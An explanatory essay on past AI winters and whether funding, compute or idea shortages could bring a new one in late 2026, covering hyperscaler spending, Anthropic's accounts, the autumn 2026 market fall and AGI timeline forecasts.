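American AI research depended on the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. Most of that money went to MIT and Stanford, without formal competition or any commitment to deliver particular results. One MIT computing project spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999).

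In 1973 Congress barred DARPA (formerly ARPA) from funding research without a direct military purpose. The law covered every field, and legislators passed it because they worried about military influence over universities during the Vietnam War. DARPA cut its support for academic AI in 1973 and 1974 and attached more conditions to the rest. Disappointing results made AI harder to defend, but they were not why Congress passed the law.

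Haigh doubts that these cuts amounted to a winter. Membership of the main American association for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, a period usually described as the coldest. Haigh argues that the cuts hurt a few famous laboratories, whose members later wrote the field's history. The membership figures show that the "lasting collapse of interest" in the usual definition of a winter did not happen in the 1970s, at least in the United States, though they don't measure total funding.

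### Expert systems and Lisp machines

The next boom was in expert systems, which grew out of the lesson of DENDRAL. An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as rules, such as "if the order includes a disk drive and no cabinet has room for it, add a cabinet", and a separate program applies them. The best known, XCON, started with 480 rules and checked and completed computer orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Senator puts investment in expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985.

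Governments also invested in AI. Japan had started its Fifth Generation project to build computers that could reason with knowledge and converse in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum, a leading developer of expert systems, persuaded many Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles. In 1983 DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, won support in Washington by promising specific military applications, including a self-driving vehicle. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, his colleague Robert Kahn thought it somewhat foolish to make such promises because research was too uncertain.

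At the 1984 panel where Drew McDermott sketched his worst case, Roger Schank of Yale described how it might happen. Large companies had set up AI groups staffed partly by people with little training in the field. The companies' presidents would complain to senior Defense Department officials when these groups disappointed them. Ron Ohlander of DARPA replied that government funding, once started, was likely to continue for a while. In the transcript by McDermott and colleagues, Schank also recalls a DARPA official who complained of having more money than there were researchers to spend it on.

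The companies' trouble came from maintaining the rules. When DEC introduced a new product, somebody had to add rules for it and check that they didn't conflict with the old ones. A set of 480 rules contains about 115,000 pairs that might conflict, and doubling the number of rules roughly quadruples the number of pairs. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, according to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. If each cost $100,000 a year, the total was about $6 million a year, which DEC could easily justify but a company whose expert systems saved it $1 million a year could not. Expert systems were also unreliable on cases outside their rules and could not learn from those cases.

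The hardware market collapsed for a different reason. Companies such as Symbolics sold expensive workstations designed to run Lisp, the programming language that most AI researchers used. By 1987 general-purpose workstations from Sun and Apollo had overtaken them at far lower cost, because those companies had many more customers. The specialised machines had failed more than AI had, since expert systems could run on the cheaper computers too. But the collapse ruined investors who had put money into AI. *Comments on Martin Lam's article* quotes a July 1990 *Wall Street Journal* headline that described the American AI industry as facing "Slow Growth, Big Cutbacks".

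DARPA dropped its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and stopped new AI spending under Strategic Computing in 1988. Budget cuts contributed, and the agency moved its money to high-performance computing for numerical work. Japan's project ended in the 1990s without reaching its original goals.

Strategic Computing is the closest historical parallel to today's bet on scale. According to War on the Rocks, its founders believed that connecting many processors would give AI the speed it had lacked. However, they had no measurements showing that rule-based software improved with more computing power. Scaling laws now provide such measurements for language models, though only for loss.

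### Conditions for a winter

The table separates the three causes in each episode.

| Episode | Promise | Technical limit | Who withdrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, 1966 | Readable English from Russian papers | Word meanings depend on context | Defense Department, CIA and NSF |
| British AI, 1973 | General-purpose intelligence within decades | Combinatorial explosion | Science Research Council |
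| American university AI, 1973–74 | Machines able to do any job by the mid-1980s | Methods worked only in small artificial settings | ARPA, under a new law |
| Expert systems, late 1980s | Specialist ability from a few hundred rules | Rules were brittle and costly to maintain | Corporate customers and investors |
| Strategic Computing, 1987–88 | Self-driving military vehicles | Vision and reasoning software was not ready | DARPA |

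In these cases, a few funders could each do great damage by withdrawing support. One committee's opinion discouraged several agencies at once, and British researchers had few alternatives when the Science Research Council lost confidence. The 1980s boom had more sources of money, but many companies had invested for the same reason and became disillusioned at the same time.

Early AI also earned almost nothing from users, so researchers had to keep persuading sponsors that a great success was near. Expert systems did earn money, but not enough customers found them worth maintaining. Haigh compares them with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both came out of laboratories at about the same time and reached the market through startups, but ordinary companies could use databases without employing specialists to rewrite them constantly. Oracle, which sold databases,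 became one of the world's most successful businesses.

Small demonstrations hid the technical limits. The most famous was SHRDLU, a 1971 program by Terry Winograd that answered questions in English about coloured blocks on a simulated table. Winograd later said that the published dialogue was carefully scripted and that the program was never robust, even with blocks.

Finally, no other method was ready to replace the ones that failed. After logic ran into the combinatorial explosion, researchers turned to hand-written knowledge, but they took years to build commercial systems with it. When expert systems disappointed, the statistical methods that would eventually replace them were only beginning to be used outside the laboratory. Customers also had cheaper alternatives outside AI, including human translators and ordinary software.

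These conditions lasted for years before funding fell. The limits of machine translation were visible by 1962, when the Georgetown team needed people to correct its system's output. A funder's decision usually determined when each winter began, and some of those decisions resulted from general budget cuts or politics.

### What continued

AI research continued through both winters. Researchers developed DENDRAL's successors, including the medical program MYCIN, in the 1970s. In the second winter, DARPA's work on speech recognition progressed well, and an autonomous driving project it had funded at Carnegie Mellon contributed to later vehicles. In 1993, DARPA (then called ARPA) and the NSF set aside up to $2 million a year for three years for new work on language technology, according to Language Industry Monitor's *ARPA's Deep Pockets* (1993). In South Korea, AI funding rose steadily through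 the late 1980s and early 1990s. Expert systems survived as a feature of other products, including Oracle's databases.

Work on neural networks also continued. Because most people took AI to mean symbolic AI, researchers who returned to neural networks in the 1980s used names such as machine learning and pattern recognition. Counting uses of the term "AI" therefore makes the winter in research look deeper than it was. By 2010 books used the term less than a third as often as at its peak, but the methods behind today's language models were already under development, and Google and Amazon were earning money from related techniques in search and recommendations.

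### Winters that did not come

*Unthinking Machines* (MIT Technology Review, 2011) reports that several founders of AI met at MIT in May 2011 and harshly criticized the field's past few decades. Minsky asked why there were no robots to send in to repair Japan's damaged nuclear reactors. In 2012, a neural network breakthrough in computer vision started the present boom.

The next warnings came at the end of the 2010s. Brendan Dixon, a software architect who had built an expert system at IBM in the 1980s, predicted in about 2018 that hype would lead to another AI winter. In December 2019, he wrote in Mind Matters' *Just a light frost—or AI winter?* that the field was already cooling. He cited leading researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, who had said that a system with superhuman skill at one video game could not play any other, and Facebook's director of AI, who had said of building ever larger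 systems, "At some point we're going to hit the wall." Companies had also scaled back their hopes for driverless taxis. The same month, an AI researcher posted *Selected Quotes from "The Dark Ages of AI Panel Discussion"* (2019), remarking that much of the 1984 transcript could have been about the present.

Within a year OpenAI had built GPT-3, with more than a hundred times as many parameters as its predecessor. It could translate, answer questions and write simple programs without separate training for each task, which addressed much of Bengio's complaint about narrowness. His other complaint, that such systems need far more data than people do, still holds. By 2024, according to figures Senator cites, companies were investing more than $252 billion a year in AI. Marcus's 2022 warning of a wall also came shortly before a large improvement.

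Dixon and his sources were right about several limits of the systems they knew, as Schank had been in 1984. The later period differed partly because training on text at a much larger scale was ready to try, and partly because of who funded AI. In the 1980s, a manufacturer could close its AI group and go on making the same products. By 2019, Google and Facebook relied on machine learning in their main businesses, so disappointment with driverless cars gave them little reason to stop funding it.

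## Could money or computing power run short and bring a winter now?

By autumn 2026 the big technology companies had nearly used up the spare cash that kept AI research going through the late 2010s. Amazon, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, each spent more in the third quarter than their operations brought in.

If AI abilities stalled, investors would lose their main reason to pay for larger data centres, and funding would fall, as the winter argument predicts. A winter could also begin in the financial markets. If lenders refused money or charged more for it, developers would buy fewer chips, researchers would run fewer experiments, and progress would slow. The funding collapse would then cause the stall, and nobody could predict it from the models' abilities beforehand.

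### Chips, memory and electricity

In its 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*, Epoch AI examined whether electricity, chip manufacturing, training data or a "latency wall" would stop the largest training runs from growing about fourfold a year. The latency wall exists because a model's layers do their calculations one after another, so each training step takes some minimum time however many chips a company adds. Epoch concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 2,000 times the 10²⁶ operations that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under, so these limits are far from stopping any single run.

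Chip supply, though, is growing less than fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest run grew fourfold a year, its share of the world's new chips would have to grow 1.6-fold each year, or 6.6-fold over four years. Developers would eventually have to take those chips from paying customers.

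AI chips also need fast memory, which only a few companies make. According to International Business Times Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026), Meta raised its spending forecast earlier in the year partly because it expected components to cost more, as chip and memory prices climbed. Because prices are rising, part of the growth in capital spending buys no extra compute.

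Epoch's researchers thought companies could probably get the chips and money to build the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030, but might not get the electricity. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports their April 2025 estimate that it would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts, about the output of nine large nuclear reactors. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Power Demands of Frontier AI Training* estimated the capacity of all American AI data centres at about 5 gigawatts. Developers can reduce the problem by spreading work over several sites, which is easiest when the work is answering customers' questions.

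Shortages of this kind delay growth but don't remove the compute that companies already have. In October 2026, for example, Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that growth will continue to 2030, but lists investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons it might not.

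### Spending and revenue

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks capital spending by the four largest builders of data centres, known as hyperscalers. The table shows their spending plans for 2026 and the yearly growth of their cloud businesses, which rent out computing power. The growth figures come from *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), an analysis on a German investment site.

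| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October | Cloud revenue growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | 39% |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | 103% |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion | 48% |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | no cloud business |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion | |

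The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after operating costs and capital spending, was $62 billion over the previous 12 months, down 70% from a year earlier. Amazon and Alphabet both expect to spend significantly more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a combined $1 trillion. Bank of America's estimates, reported in LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), go as high as $1.163 trillion, which would leave the hyperscalers about $163 billion short of cash.

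That is faster than JP Morgan expected. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI*, the bank projected that companies would build 122 gigawatts of data centres between 2026 and 2030 for $5 trillion to $7 trillion. It thought that cash flow and high-grade bonds could probably cover the $700 billion needed in 2026, but that the markets could not supply all of the $1.4 trillion needed in 2030. If the hyperscalers spend $1 trillion in 2027 and their spending keeps growing at the same rate, it will reach $1.4 trillion in 2028.

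Customers are paying for much of this capacity. Amazon's quarterly cloud revenue rose by about $13 billion in a year, to $46 billion, and quarterly revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, rose by about $11 billion, to $33 billion. Together, these increases amount to roughly $95 billion a year, compared with the $390 billion that the two companies plan to invest in 2026. The comparison is rough, because some of the growth has nothing to do with AI, Amazon's investment includes warehouses, and many of the new data centres haven't opened yet. Still, revenue has to keep growing quickly for several years to repay the investment.

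The companies have large order books, at $578 billion for Amazon's cloud business and $664 billion for Oracle, but some of these orders come from AI developers, who can pay only if their own sales keep rising.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic, one of these developers, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 12 times as much as a year earlier, according to its share prospectus as reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Growth over the previous quarter slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. The increase in dollars also shrank, from about $6.8 billion to about $5.4 billion, based on the revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of the year given in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

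Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. It mainly blamed the high price of computing capacity rented on short contracts, which suggests that demand had outgrown the capacity it already had. The loss also includes $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without those charges, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its net loss of $23.3 billion came mostly from an accounting charge on convertible notes, so it is a poor measure of how the business is doing.

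Anthropic's spending commitments are a bigger risk than its quarterly loss. The company has promised to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all on compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments outside that total. Together, these amounts equal more than 15 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace.

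If Anthropic had to pay this money evenly over ten years, it would owe about $105 billion a year. Its revenue is $68 billion a year at the third quarter's pace. Two more quarters of 47% growth would raise that to about $147 billion, enough to cover the payments but not all its other costs. If growth stopped, Anthropic's $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit would cover less than a year and a half of payments. Suppliers such as Amazon and Google would then lose some of the orders that justify their own construction.

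Customers will keep paying only if the models earn or save them money. According to Asianet Newsable's *Gary Marcus Warns OpenAI Could Become ‘WeWork Of AI’*, Marcus said a Bank of England study of about 10,000 decision-makers showed limited productivity gains so far. Anthropic's customers have nonetheless spent as if the gains were real. The number spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to more than 11,900, and existing customers spent roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Some of that spending may be on experiments that companies will later cut back.

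### Cheaper tokens and open models

In 2023 Marcus warned that AI companies were training similar models on similar data with similar techniques, so none would keep a lead for long and price wars would erode their profits. He now adds that the Claude 5.5 models reportedly cost $10 billion to develop, and that running models is also expensive.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, increase this pressure. Any company with suitable chips can sell access to one, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it. A customer who needs only last year's abilities can use such a model and pay little, so leading developers can charge a premium only for abilities that open models lack. If the best models stopped improving, open ones would catch up and the premium would disappear. A stall is therefore more dangerous to AI companies than to AI users.

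Up to September 2026, rising use had more than made up for falling prices, at least at Anthropic. Contractual discounts and lower prices on new models reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but higher use added about $6 billion. Epoch estimates that costs are falling five- to tenfold a year. If that continues, a company that passes all the savings on to its customers will need use to grow as fast as costs fall to keep its revenue steady.

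### The market fall of autumn 2026

Shares in AI companies peaked in early October. Later that month Alphabet reported that its cloud revenue had doubled, and its shares fell 12.3% in a day, a loss of about $500 billion. Demand was clearly strong, so investors were probably reacting to the cost of meeting it.

The Nasdaq, an American share index with many technology companies, then fell 5.5% on 5 November, after the Democrats won the midterm elections. Ya Libnan's *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026) reports that investors feared new limits on building data centres. Higher interest rates had already made it harder for smaller companies to raise money. Within days, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left amid a scandal. By the low point, Nvidia's shares had almost halved from their October record.

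Huang's departure mattered because Nvidia had been financing its own customers. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a small cloud company, banks lend it another $20 billion because Nvidia supports it, and the company spends all $30 billion on Nvidia's chips. If Nvidia withdraws, the banks may too, and Nvidia would then lose $30 billion in sales. Marcus was explaining this danger on CNBC on 12 November when a news bulletin reported that Nscale, one of these small cloud companies, had taken on more than it could afford. He wrote the next day that the falling share prices "sure look like a bubble popping to me", though he added that he could be wrong again.

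Marcus went further on 16 November, writing in *Game over, man* (2026) that it looked like "game over" for the current AI bubble. He thought Anthropic would struggle to sell its shares at the price it wanted. Three days later, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each. According to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), the sale raised more than SpaceX's record $75 billion in June and about three times as much as the next largest after SpaceX's, by the memory maker SK Hynix in July. The shares closed the first day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion.

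Marcus had written that Anthropic hoped for a $2 trillion valuation and would be lucky to get $1.5 trillion, which is roughly what the offer price implied. But the sale showed that a leading developer could raise a record sum during a panic. It did not show that investors will get their money back or that weaker companies could do the same, and OpenAI had repeatedly delayed its own listing. The roughly $81 billion raised covers only about 9% of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments.

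Share prices then moved in both directions within two weeks. Anthropic's shares briefly fell below $83 before reaching $110.76 on 1 December, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026). Nvidia's shares were still about 34% below their record, even after Huang's surprise return. HeadTopics' *US Stocks Rise as Nvidia and AI Shares Extend Recovery* reports that the S&P 500, a broader American index, had fallen more than 11% from its peak but was back within 5.3% of it.

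The Business Times attributes the November fall to circular financing, the crisis at Nvidia and the elections. None of these is a technical limit, and AI abilities were improving quickly in the same weeks, so the fall is not evidence for diminishing returns. But it shows how a shock from outside the technology could begin a winter. The hyperscalers set their latest investment plans before the worst of the fall, so it will be clearer whether the fall has reduced investment when they next report their results, in January 2027.

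Borrowing has also become more expensive. On 2 December the yield on ten-year US government bonds was 5.08%, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates the following week, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026).

### What a financial shock would do to compute

Marcus considers the neoclouds, smaller companies that rent out AI chips, the most vulnerable to expensive financing. The German analysis lists planned investment of $38 billion for CoreWeave and $27 billion for Nebius, both neoclouds, as well as $92.5 billion for Oracle and $85.6 billion for SpaceX. These four account for a quarter of the $973 billion planned by the eight companies in the analysis. Even if they all stopped investing, the other four, the hyperscalers, would have to cut their spending by a third for the total to halve. A drop of that size would count as a winter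 if it lasted three years.

The hyperscalers can still borrow. They and Oracle issued $218 billion of high-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and on 1 December Amazon set out to raise another $13 billion. But they could choose to cut their spending, particularly if shareholders keep reacting badly to it. Even if they halved their planned 2026 spending, they would spend about $365 billion, well above the roughly $250 billion they spent in 2024.

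Chips that companies already own keep working after a crash. Suppose sales of computing power have been growing 2.5-fold a year, this year's sales are 1 unit, and no chips wear out. Sales in earlier years were 0.4 units, 0.16 units and so on, so the total installed is about 1.67 units. Three more years of growth would multiply that total by almost 16. If a crash halved yearly sales to 0.5 units and held them there, the total after three years would be 3.17 units, or 1.9 times its starting level. Researchers would have more compute than before the crash, but they would lose most of the growth they had planned for.

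### Railways and fibre optics

Investors have overbuilt useful technologies before. In the 1840s they poured money into British railway companies, whose shares lost more than half their value by 1850. Companies abandoned many of the planned lines, but the railway network roughly tripled between 1843 and 1850, and people kept using it long after share prices fell.

Telecommunications companies repeated the pattern in the late 1990s by laying far more fibre-optic cable than internet traffic needed. Equipment makers such as Lucent lent customers money to buy their products, much as Nvidia has financed buyers of its chips. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide cable network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion in debt, and investors later bought control of it for $250 million. American telecommunications companies roughly halved their capital spending within a few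 years. But internet traffic kept growing, and services such as online video later used the cheap capacity.

An AI crash could follow the same course, with heavy losses for investors and continued use of the technology, but less of what was built would last. Fibre lasts for decades. Alphabet says that about 65% of its technical infrastructure spending in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and the rest on data centres, which last between seven and 40. A buyer of a bankrupt AI company in 2030 would get useful buildings and power connections but ageing chips. It would also get the trained models, which cost almost nothing to copy but need computing power each time they run.

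### Conditions then and now

| Condition | Before earlier winters | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Very little until expert systems, and then mostly savings for a few large companies | $17 billion a quarter at Anthropic alone |
| Funders | A few government agencies, later joined by companies that lost faith at about the same time | Four hyperscalers, a few other large companies, and their lenders and shareholders |
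| Users | Research laboratories and some corporate customers | Hundreds of millions of people and many thousands of companies |
| State interest | Governments paid for most research and could end it | Governments compete for AI and can also restrict it |
| Debt | Little, since most money came from grants and company budgets | $218 billion in new bonds from five companies in nine months |

Revenue and users are the strongest protection against a winter, because paying customers give companies a reason to continue that doesn't depend on promises about the future. Having many funders gives less protection than it seems to, because four companies plan most of the spending. If two or three of them cut back, the effect would be as large as when ARPA cut its funding in the 1970s. However, the four are rivals, and each risks falling behind if it stops first.

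The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, which shows how much it values them, so it is less likely to abandon AI than Britain was in 1973. But voters can elect politicians who oppose data centres, as investors feared in November.

Debt looks like a bigger danger now than in past AI winters. A government that ended a grant in 1973 did not ask for the earlier money back, but a company with bonds has to keep paying interest even if its data centres earn less than expected. Expensive debt could therefore turn a modest slowdown in revenue into bankruptcies, particularly among smaller companies.

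### A narrower search for new ideas

Earlier winters also lasted because no replacement method was ready. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, suggest that researchers are concentrating on fewer ideas and so may again be slow to find a replacement. They analysed 7.2 million computer-science papers published between 1990 and 2025, took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and measured how unevenly researchers used them. Their measure, the Gini coefficient, is 0 when every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 when a few account for nearly all use.

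The coefficient was flat until 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 within eight years. In a simplified case where half of all keywords are popular, half are unpopular, and use is even within each half, this rise would mean that the unpopular half's share of use had fallen from 24% to 17%.

Researchers have also moved into AI. Lu and colleagues tracked about 919,000 moves between fields of computer science and found that 54% were into AI, often by mid-career researchers. They also counted each noun that recurred across papers as an idea, and found that every breakthrough brought a burst of new ideas followed by a decline. The decline was modest after AlexNet, the network behind the 2012 breakthrough in computer vision, and severe after the Transformer. They conclude that bigger breakthroughs use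 up more of the variety of ideas that the next one depends on.

The study does not show that a stall is coming. Words are an imperfect stand-in for ideas, since researchers can describe a new method with old words. The narrowing after 2017 also coincided with the fastest progress AI has made. The data do not show how long a replacement would take to find, and Lu and colleagues write that the period after 2022 is too short for a definitive claim about language models. The papers they studied also leave out work that companies keep secret, which now includes much of the research on leading models.

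Even a small minority can keep an alternative alive, as neural network researchers did for decades. The Gini coefficient measures only how attention is divided. Computer science has grown greatly since 2017, so more people may be working on alternatives to language models than before, even if their share has fallen.

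## What would a stall mean for expectations of human-level agency?

The winter argument ends with the claim that human-level agents are far off. A stall would support that claim, but how many years it should add to a forecast depends on how the forecaster arrived at a date. Many forecasters start from effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. They guess how much of it human-level agency would take and then work out how long developers will need to reach that amount.

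### A worked timeline

Suppose human-level agency needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's best models. If effective compute grows g-fold a year, the wait in years is

ln(1,000) / ln(g)

A thousandfold increase in effective compute takes 4.3 years (ln 1000 / ln 5) at fivefold annual growth and 17 years (ln 1000 / ln 1.5) at 1.5-fold annual growth. The wait is four times as long at the slower rate, even though effective compute keeps growing.

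Effective compute has recently grown more than fivefold a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that better algorithms multiply it about 3.5-fold a year, though their data fit anything from twofold to 37-fold. If the largest training runs also grow fourfold a year, effective compute grows 14-fold a year and reaches 1,000 times its starting level in 2.6 years.

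Nobody knows whether 1,000 is the right multiple, so the table gives the arrival year for several multiples, counting from the start of 2027. In the last column, fivefold growth lasts until the end of 2030 and then drops to 1.5-fold.

| Effective compute needed | Fivefold growth | 1.5-fold growth | Fivefold to 2030, then 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 2029 | 2038 | 2029 |
| 1,000 times | 2031 | 2044 | 2032 |
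| 10,000 times | 2032 | 2049 | 2037 |
| 1,000,000 times | 2035 | 2061 | 2049 |

### By 2030 or much later

The last column illustrates an argument by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. In *The case for AGI by 2030*, Todd (2025) expects growth in computing power and in the number of AI researchers to hit bottlenecks around 2030. He concludes that either transformative AI will arrive by about then or progress will slow considerably. 80,000 Hours (2025) sees a "good chance" that human-level AI will not arrive by 2030.

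The argument is about how probability spreads over the years. Suppose a forecaster thinks the multiple lies between one and a million, with every tenfold step equally likely. On the schedule in the last column, the chance of arrival is about 12% in each year up to 2030 and 3% in each year after that. This gives a 47% chance of arrival by the end of 2030, 15% in the next five years and the rest later. "By 2030 or much later" is a fair summary, but it leaves out a substantial chance of arrival in the early 2030s.

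The date of the bottleneck is less certain than Todd's summary suggests. The financing problem that JP Morgan expected in 2030 could arrive in 2028 if the hyperscalers keep raising their spending at the current rate. If fast growth ended in 2028, a system needing 1,000 times today's effective compute would arrive in 2038 instead of 2032.

AI could also remove the shortage of researchers by doing their work. If it could improve algorithms quickly without more chips, progress would speed up just when Todd expects it to slow. Forecasters call this possibility a software-only singularity. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also expected progress to slow as training compute and human labour grew more slowly, but their forecast did not yet account for AI's own contribution to research.

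Finally, the calculation assumes that enough effective compute will produce human-level agency. If an agent must learn on the job in a way that today's models can't, the wait also includes the time needed to discover how to build one that can, which can't be predicted from any growth rate.

### Time horizons when compute slows

Whitfill and colleagues applied similar reasoning to METR's time horizon. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also use compute, and further improvements may get harder to find. From these assumptions and the steady trends of 2019 to 2025 they derive

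growth in time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth in compute

Here γ measures how strongly the time horizon responds to training compute. Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute with the same algorithms multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8. The parameter r measures how strongly algorithms respond to compute for experiments, and they take it to be about 0.95.

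In the model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Both rates are measured on a log scale, so halving fourfold annual growth gives twofold annual growth, and a time horizon that doubled every seven months would instead double every 14 months. Adding human researchers to the model changes the reduction only slightly, from 50% to 45%.

Whitfill and colleagues checked the relation on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of models whose members share algorithms but differ in compute. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation within them, and 95% after correcting for the Llama models all having trained on the same amount of text. The gains seemed to level off somewhat at the largest sizes. Two families are a small sample, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive.

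They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. A time horizon of one month at 50% success would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success the delay would be seven years, because the horizon starts out shorter and more of its growth has to happen in the slow years. The levelling-off would delay a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two.

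These dates are already outdated. At one doubling every seven months, GPT-5's horizon of about two hours in August 2025 would have reached a working week in early 2028. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly did so more than a year earlier. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's recent acceleration, so the cause must be partly something else, such as spending on experiments or research done by AI. Whitfill and colleagues deliberately leave research done by AI out of their main model, and say their forecast holds only until a software-only singularity begins. The proportional rule is most useful if AI does not take over much of the research.

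### What forecasters expect now

Most current forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which people define in different ways. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people can typically do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes a test in which a system must pass a full set of such tasks, and teams of people with complete access to it must then search for months without finding a weak point. Legg expected full AGI, which includes exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

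Demis Hassabis defines AGI more demandingly, as a system with every human cognitive ability. One proposed test is whether a system trained only on knowledge from before 1911 could work out general relativity. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) traces his forecast, which was five to ten years away in December 2025, around 2030 in May 2026, and two or three years away in October. In April, Hassabis still listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved, and an employee needs all three. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, accepts the definition, prefers the older estimate and expects no AGI this decade.

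The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has the shortest timelines of these. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. At that point a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than on the world's best researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

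Their biggest single reason was METR's study of Anthropic. If the company is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even under the most aggressive version of the group's model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. But METR would not be surprised if the overall figure were 1.3, in which case AI alone would make progress only about 1.24 times as fast.

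Anthropic's redactions make it hard to say which number is closer. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of such forecasts who thinks the METR report "is missing too much". METR's Ajeya Cotra, who is among the most alarmed, also wants far more concrete evidence. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns that small changes in acceleration can move the date a lot.

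The group's own forecasts illustrate the warning. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. Gary Marcus had declared the scenario "officially" postponed a month earlier, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. By April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 back to mid-2028. One reason was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much that he cut the required 80% time horizon from three years to one. The requirement is therefore partly a judgement, and in August the group conceded that its method of anchoring to time horizons had "huge weaknesses", since possibly no finite time horizon corresponds to automated coding.

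Researchers look much more cautious in surveys. In a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Of the 475 respondents, 67% were academics and 19% worked in companies (*Teun van der Weij's Shortform*). The question was about whether scaling would work, not when AGI would arrive, so a person could agree with the majority and still expect a new idea to produce AGI by 2029. The survey also came out in March 2025, before most of the progress in agents.

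For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers agreed that AI might come to improve itself but disagreed about when. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies, so a survey made up mostly of academics will probably lean towards scepticism too.

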